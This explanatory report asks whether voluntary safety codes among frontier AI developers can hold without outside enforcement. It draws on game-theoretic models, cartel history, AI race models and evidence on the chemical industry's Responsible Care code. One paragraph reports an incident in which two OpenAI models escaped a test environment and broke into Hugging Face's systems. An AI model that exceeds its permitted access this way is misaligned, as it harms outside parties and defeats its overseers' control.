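# Can voluntary codes among AI developers hold without outside enforcement?

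## What a voluntary code is and what AI developers have signed

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their models write software and help with research. The same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, so developers test new models and build safeguards into them. This work takes time and money, so each developer may gain by being a little less careful than the rest, even if it would prefer that all of them be careful.

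*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how competition could lead AI companies to cut safety testing. Suppose one company spends less on testing and more on speed. Its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' get worse, which gives them a reason to cut their own testing. If they all do, they finish in much the same order as before, with riskier products. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Drug companies also profit from speed, and Askell and colleagues think they avoid this problem mainly because regulation, liability and the market have made safety failures expensive for the company responsible. The argument depends on a real advantage to being first, which they grant may not exist, since latecomers can copy the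 leader's work. It also assumes that companies care only about profit, which Askell and colleagues do not believe but use as a worst case.

By 2026 the people running these companies were describing their position in similar terms. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the head of Anthropic, calls for slower progress and describes a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports experts' explanation that the employees appealed to Washington because no company can credibly slow down alone without risking ground to less cautious rivals. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November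 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted AI companies to agree on shared limits to how capable their systems become. Such an agreement would be a voluntary code unless a government wrote it into law.

### Codes, monitors and enforcers

A voluntary code is a set of promises about conduct that companies adopt although no law requires them to. One company can adopt a code alone by publishing its own safety policy, or several can sign the same text. Governments often take part by hosting the signing or publishing the text, and they sometimes hint that a law will follow if the promises fail. Michael Lenox, a business scholar who studied pollution codes, considers the threat of future regulation the most obvious pressure on an industry to regulate itself (*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, 2003). A code is still voluntary under such pressure as long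 as companies can legally refuse or leave it.

Outside enforcement means that a body the members do not control can penalize a member for breaking the code, as a regulator with the power to fine companies can. Third-party monitoring means that someone independent of a company checks whether it follows the code. Monitoring reveals breaches but does not itself punish them.

Amodei's September 2026 proposal is monitoring in this sense. He wants frontier developers to give independent evaluators the same kind of lasting access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). An evaluator may well notice that a team has skipped a test, but access alone doesn't give them the power to fine the company or stop the release.

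A code without outside enforcement can still have a monitor, and members who break it can still be punished. If the monitor makes a breach known, customers can leave, employees can resign and the other members can expel the offender. Some groups have punished offenders harshly without help from the state. Lenox cites New England lobstering communities where a lobsterman who overfishes may have the buoys cut from his traps. Modern companies are limited to milder punishments, because civil law forbids destroying a rival's property and antitrust law forbids collective boycotts. A member that dislikes its punishment can also quit the code.

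OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In its safety policy, OpenAI pledges to pause development at a risk level it calls "critical" until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had when Nolan reported the story. Outsiders knew enough to debate whether the pledge applied, but only OpenAI had the authority to decide.

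### How a code can go wrong

Suppose the garages in a town agree to replace only the car parts that need replacing, and each hangs a badge in its window advertising the promise.

They have a reason to do this because businesses in the same trade share a reputation, which any one of them can damage. Most drivers cannot tell a good repair from a needless one, so if a newspaper catches one garage billing for work it never did, customers become wary of every garage in town. Lenox recounts that after the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the share prices of other chemical companies fell too. A careful company therefore has a selfish interest in how its careless rivals behave. A serious accident at one AI developer would probably bring suspicion, and perhaps legislation, on the others.

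Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising the same restraint. For example, a garage that never joins the code goes on replacing sound parts, yet still gains business as the town's garages earn a better reputation. A member can also free ride by skipping the costly part of the promise while the others keep it.

A member that joins the code but does not do what it requires is shirking. Economists call this moral hazard. In the town, a shirking garage hangs up the badge and carries on as before. The badge may even make matters worse, because customers who trust it stop checking their bills.

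A code can also suffer from adverse selection, meaning that it tends to attract poor performers because they gain most from its good name. If any garage can display the code's badge for a small fee, the garage with the most complaints has the most reason to pay. Good garages may then question whether they want to be associated with it.

Members of a voluntary code can screen out the worst applicants. They can also monitor one another and expel those who shirk, which Lenox thinks would also discourage poor performers from applying. To deal with firms that never join, Lenox suggests making membership a reliable sign of good conduct, so that the public rewards members and directs its pressure at nonmembers.

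Lenox's scheme shows why a company can't be judged only by whether it signed a code. He sorts companies by whether they join and whether they actually restrain themselves. Leaders do both, while laggards join without restraining themselves. Companies that stay out include free riders, but also loners, which behave well for their own reasons. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the White House lunch where the 2026 Accord was agreed but did not sign it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Not signing doesn't by itself make them free riders, and both had signed the earlier joint codes of 2023 and 2024.

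### The main AI codes

The first joint code came in July 2023, when seven companies made eight promises at the White House. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) covered security testing before release, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and public reports on what each system can and cannot do. Apple became the sixteenth signatory a year later, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

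By May 2024, developers had started to publish safety frameworks, policies that link a model's capabilities to the safeguards it must have. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, each promised to publish one by the next summit, in France. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to set thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep the model's risk below them. The UK government had added more organisations to the list of signatories by February 2025.

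The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. It is backed by the EU's AI Act, and companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. The most recent code is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee it all.

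| Date | Code | Who signed | What was promised | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; sixteen companies by July 2024 | Testing before release, protection of model weights, public reporting and five other promises | No named body | No stated penalty |
| From September 2023 | Company safety frameworks | Each developer for itself, starting with Anthropic | Stronger safeguards as models become more capable | Mainly the company itself | No penalty in a company's own policy |
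| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen companies at first, from the US, Europe, the Middle East and Asia | A published safety framework with risk thresholds | Each company, which explains what part outsiders play | No stated penalty |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others; xAI only the safety chapter; not Meta | Transparency, respect for copyright, and risk management for the most capable models | The European Commission's AI Office | No fine under the code, but fines under the AI Act behind it |
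| September 2026 | White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee | An auditor that each company hires | No stated penalty |

Over three years, the joint American codes have moved somewhat towards monitoring but hardly at all towards enforcement. The 2023 signatories promised tests carried out partly by independent experts, but O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the companies had not settled who would audit them or hold them to account. At Seoul, the companies agreed only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in judging whether they keep to their frameworks. The Accord gives that job to an external auditor, and in December 2026 the signatories set a date for hiring one. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*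 (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", a description that fits every code in the table except the European one.

### What it means for a code to hold

A code holds when its members behave differently than they otherwise would and keep doing so when it becomes expensive, and both conditions are harder to meet than they seem.

A developer that already tests every model for help with biological weapons can sign a promise to do so and keep it perfectly without changing anything it does. The same may be true of the Accord, since Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, pointed out that the signatories were already taking some of its steps in some form, or had promised them before. A compliance score, whether high or low, therefore cannot show whether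 signing changed a company's conduct. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, gave companies an average of 52% for the 2023 commitments. That score compares disclosed conduct with the text of the commitments, not with what the same companies would have done had they signed nothing. Because nobody can observe the latter directly, the usual substitutes are the same company's conduct before it signed and the conduct of similar companies that did not sign, though both comparisons can mislead.

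The difficulty of keeping a promise matters because most promises require little of a company on the day it makes them. A company that promises to delay unsafe models doesn't have to act on that promise until a model fails its tests, and the promise is hardest to keep when a rival is about to release a better model or investors are waiting for a share sale. Years of good behaviour in easy conditions are therefore weak evidence of what the company would do under that pressure.

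It can be hard to judge whether a voluntary code caused a developer's restraint. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which was a real sacrifice. The Accord was signed a day later, so the halt is not evidence that the Accord holds. OpenAI's earlier promises may have played a part, or its managers may simply have thought the release was a bad idea.

A code can hold and still be too weak to prevent much harm if its members promised little. Members can also keep some promises and break others, so it makes sense to judge each promise separately.

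Anyone designing a joint commitment that will hold should start by estimating whether each developer would gain by keeping the promise, given how the others are likely to respond to a breach. The next step is to study how older industries tried to police themselves and what AI developers did with their earlier promises. The designer can then choose the members and the wording, which should let an outsider tell whether a member has kept its word. After that, the designer decides how to monitor members and who sees the results. Penalties come after monitoring because members cannot punish breaches they never find out about. The last step is to fit the whole design within the law, which can supply penalties that members cannot impose themselves and forbids some that they might want to impose, so the designer may well have to go back and change the penalties.

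## Estimating whether each developer gains by keeping the promise

Suppose several frontier developers promise to test each new model for three months before releasing it, and no regulator can fine a company that cuts the tests short. The promise then has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each company gains by keeping it, given how the others will respond to a breach.

The usual model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player collective action problem in which both players cheat if they meet only once. But AI developers are in what economists call a repeated game. They release models year after year, and a company that cheats on one release may find that nobody cooperates on the next.

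### The condition for keeping the promise

A developer earns C each quarter while everyone complies. While it secretly cuts its tests and releases its models early, it earns a larger amount, D. After a detection lag of k quarters, the others discover the breach and cut their own tests too. From then on nobody complies, and the developer earns P each quarter, which is less than C. The developer values a dollar next quarter at d times a dollar today. If d is 0.9, a dollar next quarter is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar two quarters away is worth 81 cents.

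Complying forever is worth C/(1−d), the sum of C, dC, d²C and so on. Cheating brings D for k quarters and P in every quarter after that, which is worth (D(1−d^k) + P·d^k)/(1−d). The developer has no reason to cheat if complying is worth at least as much, which simplifies to:

d^k ≥ (D−C)/(D−P)

The left side shrinks as the lag grows, because a distant punishment counts for less. The right side grows with the profit from cheating.

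If C = 10, D = 16, P = 4 and d = 0.9, the right side is 6/12, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, the code holds if the lag is at most six quarters. Complying is worth 100 in total, while cheating is worth 96 if the others take six quarters to react and 103 if they take seven.

These payoffs are invented, and a real developer may have only a rough idea of its own. C is the profit from selling well-tested models alongside rivals that also test theirs. D adds to C the profit from customers won by releasing early and the money saved on testing. P is the profit in an open race, where accidents may bring lawsuits and turn the public against the whole industry. The weight d reflects interest rates and the company's chance of still being in business. A value of 0.9 per quarter implies a rather impatient company, since a dollar a year from now is worth only 66 cents to it. The lag includes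 the time the others take to respond, because detection alone doesn't reduce the cheater's profit.

Suppose there is a 20% chance each quarter that the contest ends for good, perhaps because one company builds a system that nobody else can match. The developer has only an 80% chance of reaching next quarter's profits, so d falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The code holds only if the lag is two quarters or less. A head start is also worth more when the contest may end soon. If D rises to 30 as well, the right side becomes 20/26, or 0.77, which is greater than d, so even a lag of one quarter is too long.

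| Situation (C = 10 throughout) | D | P | d | d^k must be at least | Longest lag the code survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 16 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | Six quarters |
| Contest may end | 16 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.50 | Two quarters |
| Contest may end and cheating pays more | 30 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.77 | None |
| Cheating pays more | 30 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.77 | Two quarters |
| Open race is nearly as profitable | 16 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.86 | One quarter |

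A company that expects to do well in an open race is hard to deter from cheating, even if it gains no more by cheating than anyone else, as the case with P at 9 shows. A code that fails this test may still be fixable, because audits can shorten the lag and penalties can lower D.

### When nobody can be sure who cheated

The condition assumes that the others eventually learn the truth, but they may see only a suspicious result. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem for cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others are selling. If the price drops, someone may have sold more than agreed, or customers may simply be buying less. If the cartel ignored low prices, cheating would be safe. Its members therefore respond to a sufficiently low price by competing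 openly for a while before they cooperate again. In this model, price wars break out even though nobody has cheated.

AI developers can't always tell whether a rival has broken the promise. A rival that releases a model two months sooner than expected may have skipped its tests, or it may have found a way to run them faster. If its model then causes an accident, the cause could be negligence or bad luck.

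When mistakes are likely, it seems unwise to let a single suspected breach end cooperation forever. A temporary breakdown does less harm but also deters less, and it has to last much longer if the others are slow to react. In the starting case above, if the others take two quarters to react, three quarters of open racing are enough to make cheating unprofitable. If they take six, the open racing has to last 21 quarters, more than five years.

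### When winning ends the game

If players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, since nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. AI developers don't know when their contest will end, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. But a company about to gain a decisive lead is in much the same position as a player in the last round. Once it is far enough ahead, its rivals can't reduce its profits to P, even by racing as hard as they can. If it goes on earning more than C after they discover the breach, it won't comply, however patient it is.

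*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that must each decide whether to pause their AI programmes. Both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. In this game a late breakout is final, so it can't be punished in a later round. A threat can deter a government only if the other side would discover the advance in time to respond.

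According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the usual economic advice to delay a risky, irreversible investment does not apply in a race to artificial general intelligence, even when companies fear a shared catastrophe. A catastrophe would hurt a company whether it or its rival caused it, so the loss cancels out when the company compares moving first with moving second.

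That conclusion depends on the rival building the dangerous system anyway. The danger then cancels out, because the company's restraint only changes who builds the system. If the rival is also holding back, a company that breaks its promise creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, and it has to count that danger as a reason not to cheat.

### Why larger codes are harder to hold together

In a hypothetical group of ten developers, each one that holds back loses 2.5 but makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 1 to every developer, itself included. If all ten hold back, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. A developer that leaves the code avoids the loss of 2.5 and still gains 9 from the others' restraint. The other nine could threaten to stop holding back if it leaves, but they would be bluffing, because they still gain 6.5 each by carrying on.

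Companies therefore keep leaving until only three remain, each gaining 0.5. If one of those three left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop too. All three therefore stay. The seven outsiders get 3 each without holding back. If each company gave up less than 1 by holding back, all ten would do so even without a code.

This is a simplified version of a problem that *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies among countries, which no third party can force to keep a treaty. One of the paper's two models determines the number of signatories and the terms of the treaty together. The other is a repeated game in which the members must not be tempted to call off a punishment. This is hard to achieve among AI developers, because an open race hurts the companies that start it as well as the company they mean to punish. In both models, treaties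 achieve little when many countries share the resource.

How many members an agreement can have and still hold depends on the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that three countries can be too many for some problems and 200 few enough for others. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* concludes that cooperation among a great many countries lasts only when they gain little from it. It cites the four-member North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a success. The White House Accord has only six signatories, but that alone doesn't make it stable.

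### How long cartels last without a court

Cartels provide a long record of companies making promises that no court would enforce. Cartels were once legal in many countries, so members could openly share information and agree on penalties, but could not sue a member that broke the agreement. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed dozens of studies of legal and illegal cartels.

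The average cartel lasted about five years, but many collapsed in less than one and some survived for decades. An aluminium phosphide cartel formed in January 1990 ended that November because a major producer refused to help raise prices. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade, largely without success, before forming a cartel in 1894. The cartel they formed in 1906 lasted fifty years. In one American sample, 64% of cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52% of smaller ones. Larger cartels often had an industry association to organize them.

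Secret cheating ended fewer cartels than the theory suggests. Levenstein and Suslow compared case studies of nineteen industries, covering fifty cartel episodes. New competitors ended just over a third of the episodes and bargaining problems about a quarter, while cheating ended only three. Studies of larger samples usually count cheating and disagreement together, and attribute 24% to 59% of breakdowns to the two.

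Cheating was rare partly because successful cartels worked hard to prevent it. Some sold everything through a single agency, so members could not undercut one another. Citric acid makers shared monthly sales figures, and a company that exceeded its quota had to buy from one that had sold less than its own. American sugar refiners had an institute where an accused firm could try to prove its innocence. Bromine makers lost their means of punishing cheaters when war stopped the German producers from exporting. Dow Chemical, the Germans' American partner, promptly began selling in regions the agreement had reserved for the Germans.

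Price wars appear to be a poor substitute for this kind of organization. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels," they wrote. Retaliation may be as much a symptom of failure as a cause, since a cartel that is already failing has more cheating to punish.

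This record probably makes AI codes look more durable than they are. Cartel members comply to earn higher prices, whereas developers that keep a safety promise pay for tests, accept delays and hope that the benefits will follow, so the gap between C and P is likely to be smaller for them. The cartels researchers can study are also not a random sample, because prosecutors picked many of them and others happened to leave good records. The findings on new competitors and bargaining should still worry anyone designing an AI code. A fast-growing company outside the code can undermine it even if every member complies, and members whose fortunes change will want different terms.

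### Models of an AI race

Economists and computer scientists have also modelled AI competition directly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much each team minds another team succeeding, from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

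If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. If μ and the enmity e are both 1, two teams choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. Two teams with half that enmity (e = 0.5) choose complete safety.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the two fully hostile teams can see each other's capability, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. This result does not necessarily count against monitoring, because the model covers a single race, in which nobody can use the information to punish a cheat. A monitor can also often tell members whether a company ran its tests without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough.

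*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during the period in which AI progresses from automating machine learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize, and it counts only the damage a catastrophe would do to its own stake. In the model, the companies finish the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that bound all three and maximized their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

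A voluntary promise to go at that slower pace would not hold in Gan's model, because each company would gain by speeding up again. If one company slowed down alone, the other two would reduce the share of computing power they devote to capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%. Companies race harder when they have more competitors, devoting 11% of their computing power to capabilities when there are two companies and 95% when there are four.

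Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an outside scenario and then set the pull of the prize so that three companies would choose 50%, so none of these figures is a forecast. Each company in the model picks its pace once and can't react to the others, so a promise fails partly because nobody can punish a breach.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han et al., 2021) adds punishment. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that earn more. Punishing everyone who takes risks can do harm, since some risk-taking is good for society. In the model, developers instead choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely, and only those that break it face a sanction, from their peers or from an institution. This led to good outcomes in every version of a short race that the paper considers. The result is encouraging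 for voluntary codes, but the model assumes that someone can impose the sanction and that a developer that has promised to accept it will do so, whereas real developers can refuse or leave.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains the model closest to the condition at the start of this section. Two companies continually choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a constant speed g, measured as a fraction of the maximum development speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's.

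When the risk is below (1−g)(α−β), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace. When it is above (1−g)α, they can, even if each is slow to notice what the other is doing, because overtaking safety research is too dangerous to be worth it. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, cooperation usually depends on each company's fear that its rival will start racing, and that fear is enough only if the detection lag stays below a maximum. In this example, a company that cheats unnoticed for a year gains a lead worth half a year of development at full speed, and it keeps that lead after its rival finds out.

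Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from letting outsiders track their unreleased models, but Armstrong and colleagues found that revealing capabilities can be dangerous. If a code limits how capable models may become, a monitor can't check compliance without learning how capable they are. Disclosing this deters cheating if rivals could respond in time to what the monitor reports, but if the race is nearly over, it may only lead developers to finish it sooner.

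### Whether cheating really pays

Askell and colleagues argue that AI development need not be a prisoner's dilemma. They describe five conditions that favour cooperation, three of which correspond to payoffs in the worked example. Shared upside means that companies gain a lot if all of them develop AI responsibly, which raises C. Low advantage means that a company gains little by cheating on the others, which lowers D. Shared downside means that everyone does badly if nobody is careful, which lowers P. The other two conditions are low exposure, which means that a company loses little if it is careful while others are not, and high trust, which means that it expects the others to cooperate.

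If D falls below C, a company loses by cheating on rivals that comply, even if those rivals never find out. It may still cut its own tests if it expects them to cut theirs. Such companies need reassurance more than punishment. Askell and colleagues suspect that people exaggerate how far developers' interests conflict and focus too much on who is ahead rather than on how well everyone does. They recommend correcting these mistakes publicly, so that each company knows the others understand what they have to gain.

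Fudenberg and Koh's model supports part of this argument. Over a middle range of risk, racing and keeping a safe pace are both stable, and both companies prefer the safe pace, but neither can achieve it alone. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it races from the start. That tiny difference is enough to make the leader race if it thinks the rival will never slow down.

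How much reassurance can achieve depends on the promise. Companies that agree to warn one another about security threats give up little, and D may well be below C. That is harder to believe of a promise to delay a release when a rival is weeks behind. Public statements can correct a mistaken belief that cheating pays, but they don't help when cheating does pay.

### Which developer is likely to cheat first

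The condition has to hold for every member, since one breach may lead the others to cheat too. A designer should therefore look for the company with the strongest reason to cheat rather than work out an average.

A company that has fallen behind may gain more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Players took more risks when they were losing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models played the same game, describes the rules in more detail. A safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but each unsafe move adds to the chance that the player will lose everything at the end. That risk falls only on the player who takes it, so the experiment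 can't show how people behave when their recklessness endangers everyone.

Another candidate is a company that badly needs money soon. In a 2011 study, Levenstein and Suslow found that changes in how much individual firms valued future profits affected how long cartels lasted, but market interest rates did not. A developer that must raise money within months may have a much lower d than a rival with a profitable search engine or advertising business.

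Nobody can measure D precisely, but a designer can calculate how large it would have to be before a company gains by cheating. The break-even value is (C − P·d^k)/(1−d^k). With C at 10, P at 4, d at 0.9 and a lag of two quarters, it is about 36, so cheating would have to bring in more than three and a half times the company's normal profit. With a lag of a year, it is about 21, or roughly double the normal profit. For an impatient company with d at 0.72 and a lag of two quarters, it is only 16.5, a 65% rise in profit. People who know the company can probably judge whether cutting its tests short would pay that well, even if they can't estimate D precisely.

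## Learning from the chemical industry's Responsible Care

The payoffs in a model are mostly guesses, so anyone designing a joint commitment should also look at what happened when real companies made one. The American chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, is probably the most useful case. Like most AI codes, it made broad promises and had no outside enforcement. But chemical plants must report their toxic emissions to the US government every year, so researchers could compare members with nonmembers.

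### How the code arose and what it required

The Bhopal disaster of 1984 turned the public against chemical companies in general. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so no company could do much to repair its reputation alone.

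The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. The association's members, about 180 companies that together made most of the industry's output, had to adopt the code or leave.

Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products and relations with neighbours. These were process standards. The pollution code, for example, required companies to keep reducing their waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

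No outsider had to check these reports. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on advice and embarrassment. It held thousands of meetings where companies could swap methods and better performers could put pressure on worse ones.

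King and Lenox thought Responsible Care might work, since executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers and some pollution controls save money. But they also saw that membership might lead a company to try less hard, because it could protect itself after an accident by pointing to the code as proof that it had taken care.

There were early signs that members were shirking. The code required them to make their safety and environmental policies public, and in 1992 campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about those policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% of the plants responded and 17% of those answered every question, or about one plant in ten overall. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able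 to give the information. The campaigners didn't call nonmembers, who might have done even worse.

### Telling selection from effect

Members of a code may differ from nonmembers because of the kind of company that joins, which is selection, or because membership changed how they behave, which is the code's effect. Someone deciding whether to copy a code needs to know its effect, but a simple comparison of members with nonmembers mixes that effect with selection.

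King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and they owned about a third of the plants. The emissions data came from the government's Toxics Release Inventory. Because some chemicals are far more harmful than others, King and Lenox gave more weight to those for which a smaller spill triggers an emergency response under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant with a given number of workers would normally emit in each sector and year, and considered a plant dirty for its sector if it emitted more.

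Responsible Care members polluted more for their sectors than nonmembers did, and they tended to operate in dirtier sectors. They were also larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals. These differences partly reflect what sort of company joins a chemical trade association, although they look like adverse selection, with polluters joining to benefit from the code's reputation. The association dates back to 1872, and most of its members in 1990 had not joined for the sake of the code, which applied to every company that already belonged.

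The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence because they knew about the code when they applied. They were also dirtier than nonmembers on average, which fits adverse selection, but so were the firms that left. King and Lenox found no influx of dirty companies and no sign that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations. They note that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully or needed fewer workers for the same output.

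### Whether members cleaned up faster

Between 1990 and 1996, Responsible Care members improved more slowly than nonmembers, relative to others in their sectors. The gap was small, about 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation among firms was 0.8, but it was unlikely to be due to chance.

King and Lenox then repeated the analysis with firm fixed effects, which remove everything about a firm that stays the same over time, such as an old factory that is hard to clean up. This version tests whether a firm's progress changed when it joined or left the association. The estimated gap grew to 0.070 a year, but its margin of error nearly tripled, and it was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left in those years, so the test could have detected only a large effect. The result gives no reason to think that the code helped, but it doesn't establish that the code did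 harm.

In a second, more robust comparison, King and Lenox looked at how fast total toxicity-weighted emissions fell before and after 1990. Before the code, association members improved at about the same rate as nonmembers. Afterwards, nonmembers sped up much more than members did, and this difference remained significant with fixed effects.

| Method of comparison | Increase in nonmembers' yearly rate of improvement after 1990 | Increase in members' rate |
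|---|---|---|
| Between firms | 10.8 percentage points | 1.7 |
| Within each firm (fixed effects) | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Between plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Within each plant (fixed effects) | 19.3 | 10.7 |

Members did improve. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and the plant-level figures suggest that members sped up their reductions about half as much as nonmembers did. King and Lenox also point out that the code may have helped nonmembers more than members, perhaps by directing critics' attention to companies outside it. If so, some of the good the code did was among nonmembers, which makes members look worse by comparison.

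### Looking for a fairer comparison

Researchers can't assign companies to a code at random, but they can sometimes find something that makes companies more likely to join and doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Economists call this an instrumental variable. A lottery for school places is similar. If the winners later do better in exams than the losers, the school is probably the reason, because winning the lottery has no other effect on exam results.

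*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses companies that own several plants to estimate the effect of Responsible Care. Suppose local regulators are pressing Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow has to cut pollution there anyway, so meeting the code's promises costs it less and it is more likely to join. Joining then binds all of Dow's plants, including one in Louisiana that was under no pressure from regulators. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants whose owners had no outside reason to join should show the effect of the code itself.

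In a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by nonmembers. Pollution at the plants studied was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference amounts to nearly four years of progress.

The method fails if the pressure in New Jersey affects the plant in Louisiana in some way other than through membership. For example, engineers might apply lessons from one plant at the other, but that would make the code look better than it was, so it can't explain why members polluted more. A better reason for caution is that the result depends on how the analysis is done. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, covering 2,735 plants, found increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution per worker, and only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain,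 but neither the draft nor the later paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

### Fewer accidents

The same two economists got a very different result for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* defines an accident as an event at work that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had 1.59 accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for nonmembers, so on these figures alone the code appears to make plants less safe.

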